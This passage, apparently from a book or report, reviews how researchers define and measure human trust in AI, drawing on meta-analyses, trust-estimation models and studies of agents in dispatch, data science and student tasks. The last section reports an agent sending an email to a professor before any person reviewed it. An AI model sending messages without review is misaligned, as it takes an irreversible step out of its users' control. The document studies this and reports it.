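In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed another definition, which is formal but not numerical. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the belief that an AI system will maintain some functionality that matters in a given context. Jacovi and colleagues call this functionality a contract. The term doesn't imply that the system has promised anything, so a controller can trust a machine in this sense without thinking that it has a will.

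To apply the definition, someone has to name the person, the system and the contract. "Ana trusts the agent" is incomplete until she specifies what she trusts it to do. One contract might be that the agent ranks at least 17 of every 20 calls correctly. Another might be that it never places a cardiac arrest below a call that can wait, and a third that it records its own mistakes. If the agent ranks two cardiac arrests too low, it has broken the second contract but still kept the first. A controller who believes it will keep both is right about the first and wrong about the second, and averaging the two would not help her.

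The definition therefore shows what a person's trust is about better than a success rate does, but measuring whether that trust is justified takes more work. Benk and colleagues write that researchers have to choose the contracts that matter, find out how well the system keeps each of them, and measure how much people trust it to do so. They note that researchers have done this mainly for simple contracts, such as that a system is as accurate as its developers state. It is much less clear how to measure whether an agent keeps a contract to treat callers fairly.

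Contracts also leave room for judgement, because somebody has to decide which ones to write. If the ambulance service doesn't think to write one about cardiac arrests, an agent that handles a cardiac arrest badly won't have broken a contract.

### Estimating a person's trust from what she does

An agent's record can show how well it performs but not how much Ben trusts it. To estimate trust, some researchers treat it as a hidden state, which a program never observes but can infer from its effects. In a hidden Markov model, the program assumes that a person is in one of a few states at any moment, such as high or low trust. Each state makes certain actions more or less likely, and the person may move between states over time. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a model of this kind by Li, Lu and Yin, who used the hidden level of trust to predict whether people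 would rely on an AI system's recommendations.

Suppose a controller accepts 90 per cent of the agent's recommendations when her trust is high and 50 per cent when it is low, and the program begins by treating the two states as equally likely. If she accepts a recommendation, the probability that her trust is high becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

If she rejects it, the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.5 gives 0.17. One rejection is therefore much stronger evidence than one acceptance. But if she were as short of time as Ben, she might accept 90 per cent of recommendations in either state. Her choices would then be no evidence of her trust, and the probability would stay at 0.5 however many she accepted.

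*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared such estimates with participants' own trust ratings. At the start of each trial, a model estimated the probability that a participant's trust in the delivery robot was high. The researchers averaged both the estimates and the ratings over sets of three trials. The median estimate rose with the ratings, and the researchers concluded that the model's hidden state can be interpreted as human trust.

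This is evidence that the estimates track what people report, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a median can rise steadily even if many individual estimates are far off. A supervisor could learn something from such a model about how much the controllers trust the agent on average, but she would need to know its typical error for one person before using it to single out Ben.

A model with only two states can't represent small changes in trust, so some researchers use a continuous scale instead. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) uses a switched linear model, which changes from one simple equation to another depending on the circumstances. This allows for supervisors who react more strongly to failure than to success, or the other way round. Williams and colleagues estimated the model's values from the responses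 of 51 participants. The model updates only when something happens between the supervisor and the system, since the two may communicate at irregular intervals. They suggest that an interface could use the model to follow a supervisor's trust while rarely asking about it.

An invented example shows why it matters whether people react equally to success and failure. Suppose a controller's trust starts at 0.5. Each correct recommendation moves it 5 per cent of the remaining way towards 1, and each error reduces it by 30 per cent. If the agent gets its first two recommendations wrong and the next 18 right, her trust ends at 0.70. If it gets the first 18 right and the last two wrong, her trust ends at 0.39. The Beta model gives 0.86 in both cases because it ignores order. A program that counts successes may therefore estimate a stable agent's performance reasonably well but misrepresent how much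 people trust it.

Other researchers test their models on decisions. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes how people learn to interpret an AI system's stated confidence. In the model, people translate that confidence into a belief about the system's actual accuracy and revise the translation after each trial. At first, participants believed on average that the system was about 65 per cent accurate when it reported 50 per cent confidence. They also tended to take higher confidence as a sign of higher accuracy, but they varied so much that some probably started with the opposite belief.

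On average, the model's predictions matched participants' decisions on 75 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its average log-likelihood was −0.38 per trial, which means that it typically gave the decision a person made a probability of about 0.68. These results are good for such a simple model, but guessing is an easy standard to beat. If participants had accepted the system's advice on 70 per cent of trials, for example, a program that always predicted acceptance would have been right 70 per cent of the time without representing trust. The model is wrong about one decision in four, so an ambulance service could more safely use it to plan training than to predict whether a controller will catch the next error.

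Researchers can also combine people's answers with their actions. *CRiDiT* (2026), software for testing ways to calibrate trust, does this with Jøsang's subjective logic. A questionnaire gives each person a starting score between 0 and 1. A low, medium or high score sets the person's base rate at 0.35, 0.55 or 0.75 and their starting uncertainty at 0.5, 0.3 or 0.15. The program then counts how often the person accepts or rejects the system's recommendations and calculates a second opinion from those counts, with the usual prior weight of 2.

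The formulas are the same as for the ambulance agent's record, but the counts now describe the person instead of the system. If Ben accepts all 20 recommendations, his belief is 20/22, or 0.91. If Ana rejects the two that are wrong, hers is 0.82. Like any measure based on acceptance, this one puts Ben's trust above Ana's, the reverse of what they say.

*CRiDiT* points out an odder feature of the starting score. The questionnaire includes statements about worrying over privacy and avoiding risk, and the program adds the answers to the score without reversing them, so someone who worries more about her privacy begins with a higher trust score. A programmer could correct this in a few minutes, but a user who saw only the final number could not notice it.

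### What a numerical value is good for

Benk and colleagues ask what a trust score can be used for. They focus mainly on experiments in which people rate their trust or researchers count how often people agree with an AI system. If one group averages 5 on a seven-point scale and another averages 6, it is hard to say what the difference means, or whether it equals the difference between 4 and 5. To interpret it, researchers would need a model that relates levels of trust to other quantities, such as risk and how trustworthy the system is. Benk and colleagues mention Taddeo's model among a few that might help, but in 2022 they knew of no study of human-AI interaction that had used such a model to measure trust.

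Benk and colleagues argue that researchers need to know what trust scores mean even if they only want to use them to pick the better of two designs. They adapt an example from Chiou and Lee in which people give an autonomous car the same trust score in two situations. A failure would cause a delay in one situation and kill a passenger in the other. Few people would say that the passengers are trusting the car with the same thing in both.

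This criticism applies less to the Beta model. With a mean of 0.86, someone who starts from Ana's prior should expect about 86 of the next 100 recommendations to be right. Ana can compare that with her own success rate and work out how many errors she would avoid by delegating. The mean is easy to interpret because it is a forecast of the agent's performance. A score for a person's attitude is about trust as most psychologists understand it, but it has no unit comparable to correct recommendations per 100. Researchers who call both of them trust can easily treat the attitude score as if it were as precise as the forecast.

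Benk and colleagues also doubt that a score gives designers much guidance. If people trust a system more with one kind of explanation than with another, a designer could choose the explanation with the higher score, or set a minimum score for every version. But she wouldn't learn from either rule what to improve, and the first could lead her to choose an explanation that makes people trust a poor system. They conclude that the score is at best one of many things a designer has to consider.

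They propose two alternatives. The first is to measure trust in every interaction around a system and combine the results. Their example is a clinic where an AI system looks for small fractures in X-ray images. Patients, surgeons, medical students and data engineers all deal with the system or its results, and an experiment with one doctor at a screen covers only a small part of these interactions. The approach is more realistic, but researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give a patient's trust relative to a surgeon's, so the weighting problem returns on a larger scale.

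The second alternative is to study what makes trust possible, such as useful explanations and people's ability to criticise the system's output, instead of first trying to define and measure trust. In the control room, researchers could plant errors among the agent's recommendations during training and record how many the controllers find with each kind of explanation. A designer would learn from this which kind to use. The program that decides which recommendations need checking would still need a success rate and a threshold, and the ambulance service would still have to choose the threshold.

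## Why people trust the same system to different degrees

Two controllers can watch the ambulance agent make the same 20 recommendations and trust it to different degrees afterwards. Suppose Ana rates her trust in it at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and Ben rates his at 2. A programmer could reproduce this difference in a model by giving Ana and Ben different priors or thresholds, but would still not know why they differ. People often say that trust is subjective, which can mean at least three things.

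### Three meanings of "subjective"

Trust may be subjective because it is a private state. Only Ben can feel his suspicion of the agent, so his supervisor has to infer it from what he says and does. Trust may also be subjective because it varies between people, as taste in food does. Or people may mean different things by "trust". Ana's rating of 6 might mean that she thinks the agent is accurate, and Ben's 2 might mean that he would not leave it in charge of a caller's life.

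None of these claims implies the others. Height varies between people but is not private, whereas pain would still be private even if everyone felt the same pain from the same burn. Two people can also agree on a man's height to the centimetre but disagree about whether he is tall.

The supervisor needs to know whether Ana and Ben have different attitudes toward the agent or have the same attitude and use the word "trust" differently. If their attitudes differ, she can look for a cause, such as what each has seen the agent do. Otherwise, there is no difference in trust to explain.

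### Three layers of trust

Most research on what influences trust examines how it varies between people and situations. In *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (2015), Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 studies in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, drawn from 101 papers from 2002 to mid-2013. They divided the variation in trust into three layers.

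Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may depend on age or culture. Ben may distrust the agent because he distrusts automation in general, which is also why he has never used a navigation app. Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's temporary state. Carla may trust the agent more at the end of a double shift, when she is less sure of her own judgement. Learned trust comes from a person's knowledge or experience of the system. Ana may trust the agent because she once saw it recognise a stroke that the caller had described as tiredness.

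The supervisor could distinguish the layers by comparing ratings. If Ben gives every automated system in the building a low rating, the cause is probably his disposition. If his rating of the agent rises on quiet nights, the situation matters. If he and Ana gave the agent the same rating in their first week but different ratings by their tenth, they have probably learned different things.

People could trust an agent to different degrees even if it worked equally well for everyone. Suppose Ben was on duty for five of the 20 checked calls, including both errors, and Ana for the other 15. He saw the agent succeed three times in five and she saw it succeed every time, so if he trusts it less than she does, both have judged correctly from what they saw.

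Trust also depends on the kind of task. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* (2025) reports that studies consistently find more confidence in AI for low-stakes work such as sorting data than for healthcare or criminal justice. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and colleagues (2017) considered Hoff and Bashir's framework the most detailed available on this point, but noted that it only implied that a system's field of use affects trust.

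These layers can overlap. Ben's lasting suspicion of machines is part of his disposition, but he may have learned it from a bad experience with an earlier machine.

### The person, the machine and the setting

Several teams have combined experiments to estimate how much each factor affects trust. For *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) found 29 studies of trust in robots. They could use 10 that reported correlations and 11 that compared groups. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, Kristin Schaefer and colleagues (2016) extended the method to automation in general.

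In the table, r is the average correlation between an influence and trust. The other figure is the average difference in trust between two groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Robots (Hancock and colleagues) | Automation (Schaefer and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies | 10 with correlations, 11 comparing groups | 16 with correlations, 30 comparing groups |
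| Person | r = 0.09, difference −0.02 | r = 0.16, difference 0.49 |
| Machine | r = 0.24, difference 0.67 | r = 0.41, difference 0.53 |
| Setting | r = 0.11, difference 0.47 | Too few studies |
| All influences | r = 0.26, difference 0.71 | r = 0.34, difference 0.48 |

The robot's performance, such as its reliability, had the strongest link to trust, with a correlation of 0.34. Its other attributes, such as its personality or how human it looked, had a correlation of only 0.03, but they had a medium effect (0.47) in the experiments that compared groups.

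The robot studies provide only very weak evidence that the person hardly matters. The difference of −0.02 combines only two studies. One found almost no effect (0.01) and the other a large negative one (−0.88), so the average is close to zero only if the first study gets about 97 per cent of the weight. Hancock and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant. Schaefer and colleagues, who had more studies of automation to draw on, found in group comparisons that differences between people mattered almost as much as differences between machines.

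A weak average correlation can also hide a real influence. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that trust can follow an inverted U as experience grows, first rising and then falling. A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it could be zero across the whole curve. A study of mainly beginners would show trust rising with experience, which may be why *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced users tend to trust intelligent agents more.

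There is a more basic problem with using these results to explain why Ana and Ben disagree. The strongest influence on trust is the machine's performance, but they work with the same machine, so its overall success rate can't explain their disagreement unless they have seen different parts of its record. The averages for personal traits are more relevant, but they show only how well the traits researchers chose to measure predict trust, and people could differ greatly for reasons that nobody measured.

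### How much the influences leave unexplained

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in another. The average correlation between a robot's performance and trust is 0.34, which corresponds to about 12 per cent of the variation in trust. For the person's characteristics, the share is less than 1 per cent. Several influences together could explain more, but no single one accurately predicts how much a given person will trust a robot.

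The studies' results also vary more than chance alone would explain. Hancock and colleagues estimate that sampling error, chance differences in who took part, accounts for 5 per cent of the variation among the correlations and 36 per cent of the variation among the group differences. Under the rule they adopt, researchers should treat a set of results as consistent only if sampling error accounts for at least 75 per cent of the variation.

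Their average difference of 0.71 therefore describes few individual cases well. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the unexplained variance of 0.16 would put 95 per cent of them between about −0.07 and 1.49, or from almost no effect to a very large one. Some of this spread comes from combining different influences, such as a robot's reliability and a team's culture. But results varied even more among the five studies that correlated performance with trust, and sampling error explained only 3 per cent of that variation.

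### Newer evidence on AI

Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, combined 65 articles on AI and found that the person, the AI system and the context all significantly predicted trust. Reliability mattered, but so did factors unrelated to the system's performance. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) adds perceived warmth to these factors. If Ana finds an agent's messages friendly and Ben finds them cold, Ana may trust it more than Ben does, even if they agree about its accuracy.

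Kaplan and colleagues write that their findings will let designers build systems that elicit more or less trust, as required. In *Trust in AI*, a talk about the same analysis, Hancock (2021) warned that people could use the model to increase trust even in malevolent systems. He also called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and said that human-AI teams and context were perhaps the least studied areas.

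A later and larger analysis, Yu's (2025) *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 592 effect sizes from 120 studies. By comparison, *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) drew on 2,185 effect sizes from 338 studies of trust between people. Yu also tested whether the results depend on how researchers measured trust, and noted that the variety of definitions makes earlier findings harder to interpret. More studies would reduce sampling error, but if the studies measure different things, even a precise average may not estimate any one of them.

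### Vulnerability as an influence

Mayer and colleagues, like Lee and See, include vulnerability in their definitions of trust, but experimenters have rarely studied it directly. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorted 21 studies from 2011 to 2020 by the kind of vulnerability involved.

| Situation | Average effect on trust |
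| --- | --- |
| The person depends on a robot whose competence is uncertain | 0.49 |
| The robot asks for personal information | 0.26 |
| The person could lose money in an economic game | 0.26 |
| The person is close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 |

The overall effect was 0.36, but the result of a similar new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.74 to 1.45. After McKenna and colleagues removed four extreme results, the overall effect was 0.33 and the plausible range for a new study was −0.12 to 0.78.

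They conclude that researchers who want to build trust should focus on improving a robot's performance where people are unsure of its reliability. The evidence does not support singling out that situation, because the four averages did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.53). Their significant result came from a different test, which showed only that the averages were not all zero.

The figures also don't measure how vulnerability affects trust. Most of the comparisons concerned the robot, such as whether it looked away or held its gaze, or whether people dealt with a robot or a tablet. To study vulnerability, researchers would have to keep the robot the same and change what people stand to lose. For example, they could pay some participants a flat fee and make others' pay depend on the robot's success.

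### Why a list of influences is not a definition

Such an experiment also couldn't show whether trust requires vulnerability or is merely influenced by it, because researchers have to decide what counts as trust before they can measure what changes it. Under the first definition, a participant paid a flat fee has only confidence in the robot, while under the second she may trust it as much as anyone.

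The same is true of every influence on the list. Exercise, fear and coffee all raise a person's pulse, but none of them is part of what a pulse is. Similarly, we could know everything that makes people trust machines more or less and still not know what trust is, or whether Carla, who follows the agent without thinking about it, trusts it.

Trust can also outlast the memory of what caused it. Ana may have come to trust the agent because it recognised the stroke, then forgotten the call and gone on trusting the agent. If remembering the call were part of her trust, her trust would have changed when she forgot it.

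Whether something causes trust or is part of it depends on how trust is defined. Mayer and colleagues treat the belief that a trustee is capable as a cause of trust, but if trust is defined as a set of beliefs, that belief is part of trust. This overlap can inflate correlations. If researchers ask people how reliable a system seems and then measure trust with a questionnaire that includes "The system is reliable", they will find a strong correlation partly because they have asked the same question twice.

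### Ten influences and 59,049 combinations

A long list of influences on trust is also hard to test. An experiment with ten influences at three levels each, such as low, medium and high reliability, would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. With 25 people per combination, it would need almost 1.5 million participants. Hancock and colleagues searched the literature using 21 narrower terms, such as workload and culture. At three levels each, these would give more than ten billion combinations.

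The list can also grow when one influence is split into several. Yu divides the transparency of an AI system into four qualities: how much information the system discloses, how accurate that information is, how clear it is, and how well it suits the recipient. If transparency was one of the original ten influences, replacing it with these four qualities makes 13, and the number of combinations rises to 1,594,323.

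Experimenters can solve part of this problem by testing only some of the combinations. If each influence had the same effect regardless of the others, 27 well-chosen combinations would be enough to estimate all ten effects. If pairs of influences could also affect each other, experimenters would need at least 201 combinations, which would make the experiment large but not impossible.

Some influences on trust depend on others. For example, errors by the navigation aid that Lee and See describe reduced trust more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Testing for effects that depend on three or four influences at once would require many more combinations, and nobody knows in advance which of these effects are safe to ignore.

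A theory that consisted only of the list would have the worse problem of being hard to disprove. If two controllers matched on all ten influences and still trusted the agent to different degrees, the theory's supporters could add an eleventh influence to explain the difference.

### People who build AI and people it judges

Different groups may also mean different things by trust. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. Five of the second group had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to a service.

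Both groups associated trust with positive expectations and perceived risk. These answers matched the academic definitions, which the researchers had not expected because trust is so abstract. Four of the practitioners and one person from the other group added that the task must be complex, since someone who can easily check an answer doesn't need trust. But people disagreed about what counts as a risk. Some mentioned health or money, while one person had felt vulnerable when a dating app's recommendations seemed to imply that he or she was ugly.

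The clearer disagreements concerned what affects trust.

| Influence | People who develop or manage AI | People subject to AI-assisted decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Some wanted to explain recommendations or how their team worked | Explanations were too complex or took too long, and nobody mentioned the team's working methods |
| Knowledge of AI | The public should learn what AI can and cannot do | General lessons were of little use to someone facing a particular decision |
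| Interaction | Users could explore the system and ask it for more explanation | They wanted to negotiate and not be "filtered out" |

The interviews mostly show that people in different positions want different things from a system before they trust it. They give only weak support to the claim that these groups mean different things by trust. The sample was also small, and the researchers found some participants through colleagues and friends. Four of the seven people subject to AI decisions had a background in computing or engineering, so applicants without that background might have disagreed more with the practitioners.

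The two groups may still be trusting different things. Vereschak and colleagues found that people's trust in an AI system depended heavily on their trust in those who built or used it. A caller who says she trusts the ambulance agent may mean that she expects the controller to overrule it if necessary, but Ana can't mean that because she is the controller.

The evidence is firmer that researchers mean different things by trust. In *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI Enabled Systems*, Bach, Khan and colleagues reviewed only 23 empirical studies and still found more than one definition. But this does not show that the people researchers study disagree in the same way.

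### Differences between countries

In the largest recent comparison between countries, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Forty-six per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and people in emerging economies were generally more trusting than people in advanced ones. In 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried even though more of them used AI.

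The surveys are good evidence that attitudes to AI differ between countries and change over time. They are weaker evidence about trust in the same system, since one person may have been thinking of a chatbot and another of a medical scanner. Part of the difference between countries could also come from differences in meaning between the words used to translate "trust". The surveys compare populations, so they do not show how any one person's trust changed. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same controllers for months while they worked with the same agent.

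### Pain, satisfaction and trust

Trust can be subjective and still be measured, as pain is. Nobody can feel another person's pain, and two patients with the same injury may report very different amounts. Doctors still ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, and the answers help them decide whether a drug is working. Employers measure job satisfaction in a similar way.

The comparison answers the objection that trust is private. It also answers the objection that trust varies, because a measure is useful only if what it measures can vary. People may use a scale differently, but researchers can often work around this. If Ana's rating of the agent falls from 6 to 4 after an update and Ben's falls from 4 to 2, the supervisor can learn that both trust it less without knowing whether Ana's 4 means the same as Ben's. In a large experiment, researchers can also assign people to groups at random,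 which spreads generous and strict raters fairly evenly.

When people mean different things by "trust", job satisfaction is a closer comparison than pain. Most patients understand what a doctor wants them to rate when asked about pain, but a controller asked about trust may rate the agent's accuracy, how much she likes it or how willing she is to follow it. Similarly, one employee asked about job satisfaction may be thinking of her pay and another of her colleagues. Researchers can ask about pay and colleagues separately, but as with trust, they then have to show that their questions measure what they intend.

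People can be wrong about whether they trust something, while a patient is the best authority on whether she is in pain. Carla might say she has no particular trust in the agent and find out how much she had only when it failed. Trust can also be too high or too low for the system, whereas a pain rating of 6 isn't wrong just because the injury is small. A supervisor who wants to know whether Ben trusts the agent too little therefore has to compare his attitude with its performance, but a hospital can treat pain successfully without comparing the rating to anything outside the patient.

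Researchers can check whether people mean the same thing by trust. They could describe several invented controllers, including one who checks everything, one who follows the agent reluctantly and one who never thinks about it, and ask Ana and Ben to rate how much each controller trusts the agent. If Ana and Ben ranked the controllers in the same order but gave them different numbers, they would probably mean the same thing by trust but use the scale differently. If they ranked them differently, the supervisor should find out what each means by trust before she compares Ana's 6 with Ben's 2.

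## Whether behaviour shows how much someone trusts

Ana rates her trust in the ambulance agent at 6 and Ben rates his at 2, but Ben follows more of its recommendations, according to the agent's log. Many researchers would use the log to measure trust, and *How Can I Trust You?* notes that some call reliance "trust behavior".

### The case for watching what people do

Ana and Ben may mean different things by a rating of 6, but each of them either sent the ambulance where the agent recommended or sent it somewhere else. Where they send it also affects how long a caller waits. A rating doesn't, and Ana might praise the agent only because her manager bought it. Carla, who has no opinion of the agent, would have to make one up for a questionnaire, but the log records what she does without her having to answer any questions.

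Behaviour is also easier to follow over time, because a program can record every decision in a shift. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes nine behavioural measures and points out that a questionnaire either interrupts the task or, if given afterwards, depends on memory.

Economists study trust in experiments where participants have something at stake. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews experiments with real incentives and uses "trust" to mean reliance under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. Participants who lose money by following bad advice are vulnerable in a way that volunteers paid a flat fee are not. Experimenters can also change one incentive at a time and see whether people act differently.

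### The case against

The log records Ana's and Ben's reliance correctly, but it is a poor guide to what they would do in other circumstances. If the ambulance service hired another controller, Ben would have time to check the agent and might reject much of what he now accepts.

Reliance is worth measuring because callers depend on what Ben does rather than what he feels, but that is no reason to call it trust. Kohn and colleagues describe inferring trust from behavior as an inverse problem, in which researchers have to work out which of several possible causes produced the behavior they see. Irlenbusch agrees that nobody can infer well-placed trust from use or delegation alone. For example, people share more personal data when they are competing with others who share theirs, which may reflect pressure rather than confidence.

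According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI system's predictions. If an experiment uses the same count for both, it can't show whether one leads to the other, which researchers want to know.

### What else the usual measures could reflect

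| Measure | What researchers take as a sign of trust | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | The person chooses what the system recommends | She reached the same answer alone |
| Switching | She gives up her first answer for the system's | She doubts herself, or a rule tells her to defer |
| Delegation | She hands over a task | She lacks the skill or time to do it |
| Monitoring | She rarely looks at what the system is doing | She is too busy to look |

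Agreement with the agent is the easiest measure to record and the hardest to interpret. Suppose a controller never looks at the agent's screen. When two calls come in, she picks the more urgent one 80 per cent of the time and the agent does so 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right 72 per cent of the time and both are wrong 2 per cent of the time, so they agree 74 per cent of the time. A researcher who used agreement to measure trust would report that the controller trusts the agent a good deal, even though she ignores it.

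Researchers can avoid this by asking for an answer before they show the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a switch rate, which is how often people accept a prediction that contradicts their first answer. The controller who ignores the agent would have a switch rate of zero. But this measure uses only the 26 per cent of calls on which controller and agent disagree. Asking for an answer first also changes the job, since Ben has no time to rank every call before he looks at the screen.

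Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a strong sign of trust, provided the person could have done the task herself. But her decision to delegate also depends on her confidence in her own work. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports experiments with a simulated warehouse and a ship-detection task, in which people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A controller who rates her trust in the agent at 6 and her confidence in herself at 7 may therefore rank the calls herself, while one whose ratings are 3 and 1 may leave them to the agent, even though she trusts it less.

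Some studies of delegation record whether people say they would delegate, rather than whether they do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose whether they would hand over a similar task in future. The paper calls this "intended" delegation. The choice has no more immediate consequences than an answer on a questionnaire.

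Monitoring can make trust look lower or higher than it is. Ana may check an agent she trusts because her employer requires it, and a busy controller may stop checking one she has begun to doubt. Patton describes an experiment in which people looked at an automated task less as their workload rose, although their trust in the automation fell. Measuring their trust by eye movements would have wrongly shown an increase.

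Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to control for other influences, such as workload, and to use a questionnaire alongside any behavioral measure. In the control room, a supervisor could give Ben more time and tell Ana that checks are optional. If Ben then started checking and Ana stopped, their earlier behavior would have reflected the staffing and the rules more than their trust.

### How closely reported trust and reliance go together

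If behaviour were a good measure of trust, people who report more trust should rely more on the system. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". In a similar review in her dissertation, Patton lists 25 correlations, which range from −0.23 to 0.71, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.27. At that mean, differences in reported trust account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance.

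Small samples explain some of this spread. The correlation of 0.71 came from only six people, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. The correlations in the largest study, each based on 120 or 360 people, ranged from 0.09 to 0.44. The two measures are probably linked, but the link is too weak for researchers to use one in place of the other.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a similar result from a later experiment with dermatologists. Trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in how far they followed an AI system's advice, a correlation of about 0.24. Dermatologists who trusted the system more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at keeping to their own correct judgement when the system was wrong.

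Trust and behaviour look more closely linked when people report their own behaviour. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.44 between scores on a trust questionnaire and how often people said they used generative AI. Both measures rely on people's own answers, so those who tend to answer generously, or want to seem enthusiastic about AI, score higher on both, which can inflate the correlation.

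A change in someone's trust can affect what she does even if the correlation between trust and behaviour across people is low. Suppose Ana rates her trust in the agent at 6 and follows 18 of its 20 recommendations, while Ben rates his at 2 and follows all 20. After a faulty update, Ana's rating falls to 4 and she follows 14, while Ben's falls to 1 and he follows 17. Ana trusts the agent more than Ben does but follows fewer recommendations, both before and after the update. Even so, each of them follows fewer recommendations when their own trust falls.

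Experiments that change a system's reliability test this more directly, but they disagree on whether trust or reliance responds more to the change. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people a colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50. Reliance followed the change, but trust did not differ between the two groups.

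Patton suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioral measure of trust, because people who reported more trust looked at the automation less (average r = −0.31). However, this average combines three correlations from only two studies, one with 35 participants and the other with six.

### Professionals who handed over a data task

Much of this evidence concerns systems that give advice or control a simple process. An AI agent can now do most of a professional task, so people can delegate much more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while they used the same coding agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers.

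They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not show who had left, so they had to construct a substitute. When the agent worked from the instructions alone, it built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions. The model appeared to be at least 90 per cent accurate, but this figure did not measure how well it could predict who would leave.

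Thirteen participants left the building of the model to the agent, six steered it by hand and one refused to build anything.

| Average | Left it to the agent | Steered by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required work completed | 68% | 27% |
| Validity score | 52% | 62% |

Ma and colleagues also rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who made more of the decisions themselves tended to complete less (rank correlation ρ = −0.59) but understood their work better afterwards (ρ = 0.73). One designer sent the agent only two prompts and completed everything, but could not explain how the model worked.

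According to the paper's summary, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference in validity is small in the 17 notebooks the researchers scored. Validity also did not differ significantly between participants who understood their work well and those who did not. Steering did not always prevent mistakes either. Of the 15 notebooks with a model, 11 contained the circular error, and none of the 11 participants who wrote them noticed it.

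Before the session, participants had answered four questions about their trust in AI and their comfort with delegating to it. Those with higher scores were more confident in their results afterwards (ρ = 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

The individual scores also show that delegation can be a very misleading measure of trust. On a scale where zero is about the group's average, the 13 people who left the work to the agent had a mean trust score of −0.21, while the six who steered by hand had a mean of 0.68. A researcher who treated delegation as a sign of trust would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Expertise is a likely reason, since five of the six who steered were experts in data science, and experts in this sample tended to trust AI more. With so few people, the reversal could be due to chance, but the interviews suggest how it could happen.

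Like Ben and Ana, two participants behaved in ways that their trust alone would not predict. The participant with the lowest trust score, a designer, delegated the task to AI because she did not know how to do it: "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." A data scientist with the second-highest score worked more by hand because the data were unfamiliar.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on what people say about their own behaviour. Seven of the 12 novices described themselves as more involved than they turned out to be, and none underestimated their involvement. They were describing their usual work, though, so some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar task.

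### Students whose agent sent an email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
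| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers had told the students to use the agent every time, so a count of delegated tasks would give everyone five out of five. Their trust was clearly lower for the email, and all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

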